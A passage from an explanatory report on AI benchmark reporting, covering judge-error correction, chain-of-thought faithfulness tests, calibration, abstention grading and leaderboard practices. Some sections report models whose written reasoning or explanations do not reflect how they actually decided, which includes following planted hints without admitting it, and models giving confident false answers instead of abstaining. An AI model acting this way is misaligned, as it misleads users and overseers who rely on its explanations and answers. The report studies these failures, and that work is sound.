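| Nothing from the workspace | 1.00 | 20 | 22.5% |
| Documents | 0.835 | 100 | 53.0% |
| Documents, tasks and chat | 0.90 | 100 | 74.5% |

The faithfulness column makes the model look less faithful when it has workspace information, because the two scores cover different questions. Without that information, there is no evidence to check the model's answers against, so the researchers scored it only on the 20 questions that the workspace can't answer. It correctly abstained on all of them. The model with full access also got all 20 right, under nearly the same scoring rule, so the two would probably tie at 1.00 on those questions. In that case, the model with full access averaged 0.875 on the other 80, for which the model without the workspace has no score.

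The mismatch can also mislead in the other direction. Llama 3.2 scored 0.10 on 20 questions without the workspace and 0.75 on 100 questions with it. Printing the number of answers beside each rate would warn readers of the mismatch. To compare two systems, designers also need to publish each system's rate on the questions common to both.

### How judge errors distort a support rate

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and its sources support 900 of them, a claim support rate of 90%. If the judge accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 80% of unsupported ones, it accepts 855 of the 900 supported claims and 20 of the 100 unsupported ones. The benchmark therefore reports a support rate of 875 out of 1,000, or 87.5%.

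Write *s* for the true support rate, *m* for the measured rate, *a* for the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and *r* for the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The measured rate combines the claims it rightly accepts with those it wrongly accepts:

m = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms in *s* gives:

m = (1 − r) + s × (a + r − 1)

Solving for *s* gives the correction:

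s = (m + r − 1) ÷ (a + r − 1)

In the example, this is (0.875 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.675 ÷ 0.75, which recovers the true 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and statisticians have used for imperfect screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains the same derivation.

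| True support rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 40% | 50% |

This judge understates rates above 80% and overstates rates below it. If it makes the same errors on every model, the term 1 − *r* cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from another:

difference in measured rates = (a + r − 1) × difference in true rates

With these numbers the multiplier is 0.75, so every difference between models shrinks by a quarter. The models stay in the right order, but a real four-point lead is measured as three points, and showing that it isn't luck takes roughly 1.8 times as many claims.

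The multiplier, *a* + *r* − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested averaged about 58% across *a* and *r*, which makes J about 0.15 and would shrink any measured difference between models by 85%. Those were 2024 detectors on deliberately difficult summaries, so a current judge on ordinary text should do much better. When Mohammadi used RAGAS to sort responses into clean and faulty, it rejected all of them, so its J was 0 and the correction would have required dividing by zero.

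### What the correction costs

Designers can learn *a* and *r* only by having people label some of the claims the judge has marked. Suppose the judge marks 2,000 claims, and people label a separate 200, of which 180 are supported and 20 are not. These approximate results assume the claims are independent.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 87.5% | ±1.4 points |
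| The 200 human labels alone | 90% | ±4.2 points |
| Judge's verdicts with the correction | 90% | ±4.9 points |
| PPI++ | 90% | ±3.2 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin and is the only one whose range, 86.1% to 88.9%, excludes the true rate. An ordinary error bar accounts for which claims were sampled but not for the judge's mistakes. The correction removes the bias, but its margin is wider than the margin from the human labels alone, so in this example the judge's 2,000 verdicts don't make the estimate more precise.

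PPI++, a newer method, makes better use of them. It starts with the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it according to whether the judge's rate is higher or lower on the 2,000 claims than on that sample. Lee and colleagues still prefer the older formula because it remains valid when the labelled sample and the test have different mixes of right and wrong answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. In one of their examples, getting a range less than 10 points wide takes about 200 human labels.

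A few hundred labels are affordable for most benchmarks and are enough to tell a support rate of 90% from one of 75%, but too few to rank models two points apart.

### When the judge is worse at marking one model

Judge errors are a bigger problem when they are more frequent on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of unsupported claims from both model A and model B, but accepts a smaller share of B's supported claims because B paraphrases its sources more freely.

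| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True support rate | 88% | 90% |
| Supported claims that the judge accepts | 95% | 85% |
| Measured rate | 86% | 78.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 88% | 78% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 88% | 90% |

Model B is two points better than Model A, but it is 7.5 points behind on the measured rates. Correcting both models' rates with error rates estimated from A alone halves the labelling but increases A's false lead to ten points.

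Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using judge models to mark answers right or wrong. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Using one set of error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In mathematics, the judges performed more evenly across the two models, and the estimates were more reliable. The same arithmetic applies when judges mark support instead of correctness.

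The clinical reports are probably an example for faithfulness. FActScore misjudged a claim-locked report because of how the report expressed a direction, and reports from the other methods may express directions that way less often. If so, part of the gap between 0.552 and the other scores arises because FActScore makes more errors on claim-locked reports.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and publishing the values and their difference. Using the same error rates across models might be defensible if the difference is close to zero, though he warns that near-ties remain fragile even then. Many researchers don't check their judges. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automatic methods to decide which answers were correct, 14 compared those methods with human judgements.

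Ilia and Aziz also found that a judge's overall quality is only a rough guide to how much damage its errors do. On one set of trivia questions answered by Qwen 7B, one of seven confidence measures ranked first under human labels but sixth on average under judges of middling quality.

### Self-consistency and faithful reasoning

Researchers can't use human labels to correct a reasoning-faithfulness rate in the same way, because nobody can directly read the computation behind an answer. They have to rely on indirect tests, and in 2024 Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank questioned what those tests measure.

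*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of several faithfulness tests, which often gave different verdicts on the same reasoning. The researchers who ran it took this as a sign that the tests measure self-consistency, meaning how well a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. Most tests change the question or the written reasoning, then compare what the model writes before and after. They therefore compare only outputs, and different computations could produce the same outputs.

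The Forth Bridge example shows how a model could pass such a test without reasoning faithfully. In the normal run, the model recalls 1890 and writes a sum that leads to that year, but the sum plays no part in producing the answer. In the second run, the tester inserts the claim that the work took ten years, and the model uses that figure and answers 1892. The reasoning and answer agree in both runs, and the insertion changes the answer, so *RFEval* would count the result as faithful.

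The tests are still useful despite this objection. If the reasoning supports 1892 but the answer given is 1890, the reader has a problem whether the fault is called inconsistency or unfaithfulness. But failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it, because reasoning can be consistent with an answer without showing how the model reached it.

### Training models to pass one test

Sun and colleagues examined whether six tests measure a common property by training models to score higher on one and checking whether the other scores rose too. They used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

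| Test | What researchers do | Sign of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short | The answer becomes less likely |
| Adding a mistake | Put an error into one step | The answer becomes less likely |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | The answer becomes less likely |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part | The answer stays the same |
| CC-SHAP | Measure how much each input word affects the answer and the reasoning | The two patterns match |
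| Unlearning | Remove the knowledge behind a step from the model itself | The answer changes |

For each question, a model wrote several versions of its reasoning. The researchers scored the versions with one test, then trained the model on the highest-scoring one, in some runs contrasting it with the lowest. Among the first four tests in the table, training for one raised the score on another in 96 of 144 cases, or two thirds. Nearly all the scores should have risen if the four tests measured a single property, and about half would have risen by chance if they had nothing in common.

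Two of the tests seem to conflict. Training a model on the added-mistake test lowered its paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model does well on the added-mistake test by reacting to changes in its reasoning, and on the paraphrasing test by not reacting to them. The same training could therefore raise a model's position on one "faithfulness" leaderboard and lower it on another.

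Unlearning did better as a training target, raising scores on the other five tests in 47 of 55 cases. It also comes closer to answering Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, because it changes the model instead of the text. But it can test only knowledge that the reasoning mentions, and Sun and colleagues consider it unreliable for mathematics and code because removing a number or an operator may damage the model's ability to do other calculations. Han and colleagues found the least faithful reasoning in those same two subjects.

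This is indirect evidence about the tests. Training can exploit a quirk of one test, so scores on two good tests could diverge even if both normally measure the same thing. The models were also small, and most of the gains were modest. Sun and colleagues don't claim to have validated any of the tests, and they acknowledge that no gold standard exists.

### Tests that depend on a model's mistakes

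Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, raise the different objection that some tests detect unfaithful reasoning only when a model makes a mistake. One common method plants a misleading hint in the question and checks whether a model that follows the hint admits it. Another test, by Arcuschin and colleagues, looks for pairs of questions to which a model gives contradictory answers. As models improve, they follow fewer misleading hints and contradict themselves less, so these tests have less to detect. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem.

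A near-zero rate on such a test, like the 0.04% that Arcuschin and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is therefore weak evidence of faithful reasoning. This argument applies less to *RFEval*, where the researchers supply the mistakes.

Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model might assess a patient for heart disease and explain its decision. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the decision, then guesses what the first model will decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. If the explanation gives the model's real criteria, the second guess should be better. Their score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

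gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The gain is 0 for a useless explanation and negative for a misleading one.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with five predictors. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. But in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation left all five predictors wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men, explaining that swerving into four women would have meant taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women,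 it chose to swerve.

The signal doesn't vanish as models become more accurate, because the test is about predicting a model's decisions, whether or not they are right. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from a different model that had reached the same decision, and these produced about nine tenths of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the benefit comes from having any sensible explanation of the decision, and only the remaining few points are evidence that a model's explanations contain information specific to that model. That remainder was positive in all five model families, so it is probably real.

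The score also varies widely with the questions, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes cases. It suits decisions that follow criteria. It would be hard to apply to the Forth Bridge question, because an account of how a model dated one bridge gives little help in predicting how it will date another. Because the score is an average improvement rather than a rating of each answer, designers can't use it to fill in the four-cell table or calculate a joint rate.

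### What to publish with the rate

Benchmark designers can measure claim support well enough to publish if they check the judge against human labels and avoid ranking models on small differences. Readers need four details to interpret the score.

The first item to publish is the judge model, with its exact version and instructions, because changing the judge can double the measured rate. Mohammadi recommends publishing results from more than one judge. It would be better if the judges came from different developers, since two from the same company may make the same mistakes.

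Readers also need to know how closely the judge agrees with people. One overall percentage isn't enough, since RAGAS matched 15 of 20 labels even though it marked down every response. Designers should publish how many supported claims the judge accepted and how many unsupported ones it rejected, separately for each model where practical. They have to repeat the check whenever they change the judge or the marking rules.

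The rule for splitting answers into claims can change the support rate by itself. Suppose an answer says "Work began in 1882 and lasted eight years, so the bridge opened in 1890" and cites a page that gives only the year work began. As a single claim, the sentence is not fully supported and scores 0%. Split into three claims, it scores 33%. A splitter that also extracted "the structure is a bridge" and "work took place on it" would raise the score to 60%.

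The last detail is the denominator, meaning which answers and claims the rate covers and what happened to abstentions. For the invented example above, all of this fits into a short note:

> Claim support was 90% (95% interval 85% to 95%) after we corrected the measured 87.5% for the judge's errors. The judge (name, version, prompt) marked 2,000 claims from 200 answers, each stating one fact. We excluded 14 abstentions. To measure the judge's errors, two people labelled another 200 claims from the same model. The judge accepted 171 of the 180 claims they labelled supported and rejected 16 of the 20 they labelled unsupported.

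A reasoning-faithfulness rate can't come with the same assurance, but designers can check whether a judge recognises contradictions between reasoning and answer, and publish how often it does. They should also name the test in the column heading. Another team could reproduce a result labelled "Consistent after an inserted error: 60%". If the label is only "Faithfulness: 60%", readers could easily compare it with a figure from a test that may reward the opposite behaviour.

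## Which metrics benchmarks and leaderboards publish

A carefully measured support rate is of little use if the benchmark's next edition drops it or everyone who cites the benchmark leaves it out. The four views differ on how often that happens. Supporters of a single accuracy figure can argue that extra columns cost money and go unread, and Kalai and colleagues partly agree. Supporters of faithfulness rates and of repeated runs assume that somebody will keep publishing the extra figures and that readers will use them.

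### Audits of published results

In an early audit of language benchmarks, *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance in natural language processing*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022) found that one metric dominated. They used data from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from machine-learning papers. The data end in July 2020 and include 4,812 results on 491 language datasets. The main counts cover only metrics designed for language tasks such as translation and summarisation, so they leave out plain accuracy.

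BLEU was the most common metric, appearing in 61.1% of the datasets, and it was the only metric in 80.2% of those. It measures how many short word sequences in a machine's text also appear in a human reference. It does not measure whether the text is true. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1890", the false sentence "The bridge opened in 1889" scores well because it shares four words in a row with the reference, while "Trains first crossed in 1890" scores close to zero.

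Researchers had better options. METEOR, proposed in 2005, accepts synonyms and matches human judgements more closely. It had been available for 15 years but appeared in only 8% of the datasets. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, appeared in none, but its absence proves little because it dated from 2019.

Volunteers and software entered the results on Papers with Code, so some papers may have reported metrics that never reached the site. The audit is therefore a better guide to what leaderboards showed than to what researchers measured. The labels were also so poor that Blagec and colleagues couldn't classify about a third of the 812 metric names on the whole site.

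Medical-imaging researchers also tend to leave out error bars. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours in scans, from a leading 2023 conference. More than half did not assess how much their results might vary, and only one gave a confidence interval.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) added 126 papers on image classification. Over 80% of all the papers claimed to beat earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the lead was statistically significant. The typical lead in classification was one percentage point on a test of 500 images, or five images.

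Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the chance that each winning method was no better than the runner-up. The estimate depends on the size of the lead, the number of images and the overlap between the images each model gets right. The chance was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers. Papers rarely publish the overlap, so the researchers estimated it from other data, and their conclusion held across a range of values. They calculate that confirming a one-point lead in classification takes a test set at least eight times larger, or about 4,000 images.

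Researchers can calculate an error bar on a test score from results they already have, so extra effort can't be the main reason that so many papers leave it out.

### How popular tests grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues audited grading rules instead of published figures. They checked whether ten tests from four well-known leaderboards gave a model any credit for abstaining, and nine gave none. Three of the nine, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval, were on both of the leaderboards that combine existing tests, so their grading rules affected a model's position on each.

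Even WildBench, the exception, could score an honest "I don't know" below an answer with made-up facts. Its judge models rate each response from 1 to 10, giving 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations.

The ten tests were chosen for their influence, so the nine-out-of-ten figure can't be generalized to all benchmarks. Some less prominent tests reward abstention. For example, one question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim who both run from an explosion. It asks who planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

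### HELM from seven properties to one score

HELM, Stanford's suite of language-model tests, published many metrics and later stopped doing so. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) set out to measure seven properties on each of 16 core tasks: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They covered 98 of the 112 combinations of task and property. They wanted to measure every property on the same tasks so that the other six would not be "second-class citizens to accuracy".

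The extra metrics provided information that accuracy alone did not. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. One model, TNLG v2, had the third-highest accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the researchers introduced small changes such as typing errors. The evaluation took 4,939 runs on 30 models, $38,001 in fees to commercial providers and about 19,500 hours of processor time.

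A year later, Stanford published a lighter edition. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, explain what they removed and why:

| Removed from HELM in 2023 | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Many newer models no longer revealed their probabilities |
| Robustness and fairness | Both correlated well with accuracy |
| Two of three runs with different example questions | To simplify; they hoped that overall results would remain stable |
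| A large document-search test | Very expensive to run |

Safety moved to a separate benchmark, which still covered some of the original concerns. But the general leaderboard now had one accuracy-type score for each task and ranked models by how often each outscored the others.

The reasons vary in strength. Companies had stopped revealing probabilities, but designers can instead ask a model to state its confidence, as later calibration studies do. The argument from correlation is reasonable for a ranking, since a measure that puts models in the same order as accuracy adds little. It is weaker for a buyer, who would want to know that small changes in the text cut TNLG v2's accuracy almost in half.

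The next edition, *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), also simplified the ranking. It tested 22 models on five tasks and ranked them by average score. It dropped win rates partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table, as Zhang and Hardt also found, and partly because tiny differences in score can reverse the order. Stanford kept the average for later leaderboards such as *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

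Gemini 2.0 Flash came first in HELM Capabilities with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. The table has no margins of error, but given the number of questions, the margin on each average is about 0.015, so a lead of 0.005 could easily be luck. Gemini led mainly because of its score on one mathematics test, while Claude scored higher on general knowledge and graduate-level science. Readers can see these differences in the scores for each task, which Xu and colleagues also publish, but not in the ranking.

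HELM's leaderboards still publish every prompt and response, as the original did. Anyone can use them to calculate extra metrics, such as error bars, or check the reasoning behind correct answers, without Stanford having to pay for the work. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's guide to the software, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The guide still lists efficiency, bias and toxicity among the things HELM can measure.

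### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions and publishes a calibration error beside each model's accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues looked in June 2025, every model was below 30% accuracy, and most had calibration errors above 70%. A model that gets 20% of the questions right would have to claim about 90% confidence on average to have a calibration error of 70%.

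Developers repeated the accuracy figure much more readily than the calibration figure. OpenAI and Google have both published their models' results on the exam. Although the exam is one of the best-known benchmarks and has a calibration column, calibration has not become a normal part of technical reports. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found it reported for none of the nine model families they reviewed.

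There is a reasonable case for leaving out calibration error, which Kalai and colleagues point out is a poor measure of hallucination. A model that always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible error if they are all right. These are extreme cases, but a developer who wanted to show that a model rarely makes things up would do better to publish how often it answers wrongly.

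### What happened to SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so its results can be used to tell a cautious model from a careless one. Accuracy still often becomes the headline figure, and Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example.

Their own test results show what is left out. The last column below gives correct answers divided by attempted answers. The figures for the first four models come from rounded scores, so they may be off by about a point.

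| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |

Among the four larger models, Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy but ranks second for how often it is correct when it answers. GPT-5-mini gets fewer questions right overall than o4-mini, but when it answers, it is about twice as likely to be correct.

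Gemini 3 Pro leads the larger models in both columns, so quoting only accuracy did not inflate its rank. But the accuracy figure doesn't show that the model almost never abstained, and that when it didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

The last column should not replace accuracy either. A model could raise it by answering only the easiest questions, much as a writer can raise a support rate by making fewer claims. Publishing any two of the first three columns avoids the problem, because readers can work out the rest. The designers have already done the grading, so the columns only take up space in the table.

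### Leaderboards that rank models by support

Faithfulness gets better coverage on leaderboards built to measure it. Vectara, an AI company, has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023. Its original leaderboard relies on a detection model called HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), by Vectara researchers and their co-authors, describes a second leaderboard, which they added because current detectors have limitations. It uses a judge model, FaithJudge, which is given examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The second leaderboard tests summaries, answers to questions and prose written from structured data.

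A source-faithfulness rate can remain a headline score for years. But a reader can't combine Vectara's rate with an accuracy score from SimpleQA, because the limits on the joint rate apply only when both figures describe the same answers, and the two benchmarks use different questions. Changing the judge also makes earlier and later rates hard to compare, since a model's rate under FaithJudge may differ from its rate under HHEM even if the model hasn't changed.

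Benchmarks for research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, have gone further and put citation support into the total. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, set 140 tasks that combine text with images such as charts and screenshots. Software extracts the claims from each report, pairs them with the web pages they cite and retrieves those pages. A judge model then decides whether each page supports the claim. The total has three parts:

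total = 0.2 × writing quality + 0.5 × citations and evidence + 0.3 × agreement between text and images

Huang and colleagues give the citation part half the weight because they consider it the most important requirement for research. They give writing the least weight because it is less critical to safety. These weights are judgements about what users need. Under them, a system that loses ten points on citations can recover its total by gaining 25 points on writing.

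The citation part itself combines a check that the report has correctly understood the images in the question with several measures of whether its sources support it. A judge model chooses the weights for these source measures for each task. Two systems can therefore have the same total for quite different reasons, as the full results table shows.

| System | Total | Readability | Textual fidelity of citations | Use of visual evidence |
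|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 49.4 | 84.5 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7 | 58.1 | 6.5 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.4 | 81.2 | 15.4 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.7 | 75.4 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 32.0 | 53.8 | 48.4 | 13.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have nearly the same total score, although Flash writes more readably and scores more than twice as high on textual fidelity. DeepSeek-V3.2 came fourth out of 25 on this benchmark for research with images, even though it ran without web search and can't take images as input. o3-mini had the highest textual fidelity score, but its total was well below those of the leaders.

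Publishing the component scores also lets readers check the benchmark's own commentary. Huang and colleagues praise GPT-4.1 for strong textual fidelity, but its score for this in their table is 5.6 out of 100, the third-lowest. Readers couldn't have noticed the discrepancy from the total score of 37.0 alone.

### Similar names for different measurements

Even when benchmarks publish citation scores, readers may not be able to compare them. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests of AI systems that do research and found citation metrics with similar names but different denominators. AutoSurvey, a system that writes literature surveys, calculates "citation recall" only over sentences that have a citation. ALCE's citation recall also includes uncited sentences and scores them zero. If a survey has 100 sentences, of which 40 are cited and 30 of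 those are supported by their citations, its citation recall is 75% by AutoSurvey's rule and 30% by ALCE's.

The review also includes SurveyBench, which publishes two scores that rank systems in opposite orders. It rates the content of machine-written surveys, then checks whether another model can answer quiz questions using passages from them. Answers the survey doesn't support get zero.

| System | Content, out of 5 | Quiz on the specific topic, out of 10 |
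|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch | 4.42 | 1.97 |
| LLM×MapReduce-V2 | 4.20 | 3.19 |

DeepResearch had the best content rating, but its surveys answered fewer of readers' questions than those of a lower-rated system. The test covered only 20 topics, so the exact scores matter less than this change in ranking.

Tests of scientific programming have the same problem, because designers can define success in several ways. On ScienceAgentBench, code from one version of Claude ran without errors on 92.2% of tasks but produced the right result on 32.4%. On SciCode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the individual steps and 4.6% of the complete problems. These models are old, but a company reporting on a newer one could still truthfully quote either kind of figure, and only the smaller one measures how often a scientist would get finished work. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting these measures separately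 so that readers can see where a system fails.

### What developers and the press repeat

The choice of tests limits what developers publish. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, the OpenAI reports that Kalai and colleagues examined, and Stanford's 2025 AI Index draw on many of the same tests, nearly all of which grade answers as right or wrong. Tests designed to measure hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

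Developers do publish some figures beyond accuracy, usually in long technical documents. Three examples appear among the sources that Kalai and colleagues cite:

| Developer | Document | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Launch post for Gemini 3 | SimpleQA accuracy |
| OpenAI | System cards for o3 and o4-mini and for GPT-5 | Errors as well as accuracy on SimpleQA |
| Anthropic | System card for Claude Opus 4.6 | Net score |

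A system card is a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks, with far more room than a launch post. These few documents suggest that error figures are easier to find in a system card, which few customers read, than in an announcement. They don't show that Google is less open than the others, since its technical documents may contain more.

A developer may report a metric for one model and omit it for the next. OpenAI reported calibration for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5.5, and it reported all-runs success for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both metrics are useful, but buyers can't use them to compare models if each developer chooses which to publish and when.

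Even accuracy can vary between sources for the same model and benchmark. Xu and colleagues collected published results for Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU-Pro. The model scored 51.4% on one leaderboard, 55.3% on HELM and 71.6% on a third, while its developer reported 58.1%. The sources used different prompts and settings. A second metric needs at least as much explanation as accuracy if readers are to understand it when others republish it.

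Journalists are sometimes more willing than developers to report the extra figures. Those covering AA-Omniscience, for example, mentioned the winner's high hallucination rate. A newer project by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact gives journalists no single winner to report. It asks chatbots the same questions every day and assesses the answers on five dimensions: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the results in full.

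The charity Full Fact's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that chatbots can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly another. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report by TRT Haber on the results, Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots daily for ten weeks. The chatbots were usually right, but when asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

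In another case, Gemini calculated how many migrants had reached Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total of 14,526 up to August 1. The subtraction was correct, but the answer of 12,210 still included the arrivals on August 1.

TRT Haber's examples convey the problem of inconsistency well without a ranking or a percentage, but readers can't tell from them how common the problem is. Ten weeks of daily questions produce about 7,700 answers, but they cover only 22 questions, too few to estimate how a chatbot would do on others.

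The next table compares what several benchmarks publish with what others have repeated. A dash means none of the studies discussed above tracked later use.

| Benchmark | Headline score | Other published metrics | What others quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Win rate | Calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency | Stanford's later general leaderboards have one score per task |
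| Humanity's Last Exam | Accuracy | Calibration error | OpenAI and Google publish results; reports for nine model families had no calibration |
| SimpleQA | Often accuracy, against its designers' intentions | Shares incorrect and not attempted | Accuracy in Google's launch post; errors too in OpenAI's system cards |
| AA-Omniscience | Net score | Accuracy, hallucination rate | Both extra figures appeared in the press |
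| Vectara's leaderboard | Hallucination rate | – | – |
| MMDeepResearch-Bench | Weighted total, half from citations and evidence | Ten component scores | – |
| Full Fact's benchmark | No single score in the published plan | Five dimensions | Examples of wrong and changing answers |

### Why extra metrics disappear

The table lists some metrics that disappeared or failed to spread, but it doesn't explain why. Stanford, unusually, published its reasons. One reason was cost, which applied to the repeated runs and the document-search test more than to the rest. Liang and colleagues dropped calibration because they lacked access to probabilities, and robustness because it seemed redundant. Kalai and colleagues also point to readers' limited attention, since few people can follow hundreds of HELM evaluations and a short leaderboard is easier to use.

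Habit best explains the missing error bars and BLEU's long dominance. In both cases, researchers had easy alternatives but kept doing what earlier papers had done. Habit may also partly explain why people quote SimpleQA's accuracy, since they quote accuracy for most other tests.

Commercial rivalry is a plausible cause but harder to show. A company has a reason to omit a column in which its model does badly. If that were the main cause, developers would publish a figure mostly when their model led on it. Someone could test this by comparing each model's rank on a metric with whether its developer published the result. None of the audits did so, and we can't tell from a missing figure alone whether the company was hiding a bad result or never thought to include it.

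These explanations call for different remedies. A benchmark can solve the cost problem by measuring support on a random sample of answers. If habit is the cause, a results template that includes the wrong and abstained shares might be enough. If the cause is rivalry, neither would help much, because a company could still leave the figures out of its own announcement.

### Whether publishing a metric changes models

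If developers choose between versions of a model by benchmark scores, as Kalai and colleagues argue, changing what benchmarks reward should change the models. This is likely for headline scores, which companies compete on openly, but it doesn't follow for a secondary figure in a results table. Kalai and colleagues observe that existing hallucination tests have not solved the problem of confident falsehoods.

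OpenAI's models offer evidence that developers sometimes look beyond accuracy. On SimpleQA, the newer GPT-5-mini gives about a quarter as many wrong answers as o4-mini, but it also gives fewer correct answers. OpenAI therefore released a model that would rank lower on a SimpleQA leaderboard based on accuracy alone but would misinform users far less often.

OpenAI had published error figures for the earlier model, which may have encouraged it to reduce errors in the later one. But it could equally have reduced them for its customers' sake and published the figures because it was already tracking them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need records of how OpenAI chose between versions of the model during training, or a comparison with developers who measured errors but kept the results private.

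## What reporting guidelines ask for, and whether one rule fits every benchmark

Most of the main guidelines tell evaluators to document how they ran a test and how uncertain the score is, but let them choose the metrics. A guideline that named the figures everyone should publish could stop developers from choosing different extra metrics for each model. The four views disagree on whether a standard could do more than ask for documentation, given how much benchmarks differ.

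### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They are mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors with scores and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. It also suggests reporting results for each question and lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. The draft doesn't require a faithfulness rate, but anyone with the transcripts and sources could calculate one.

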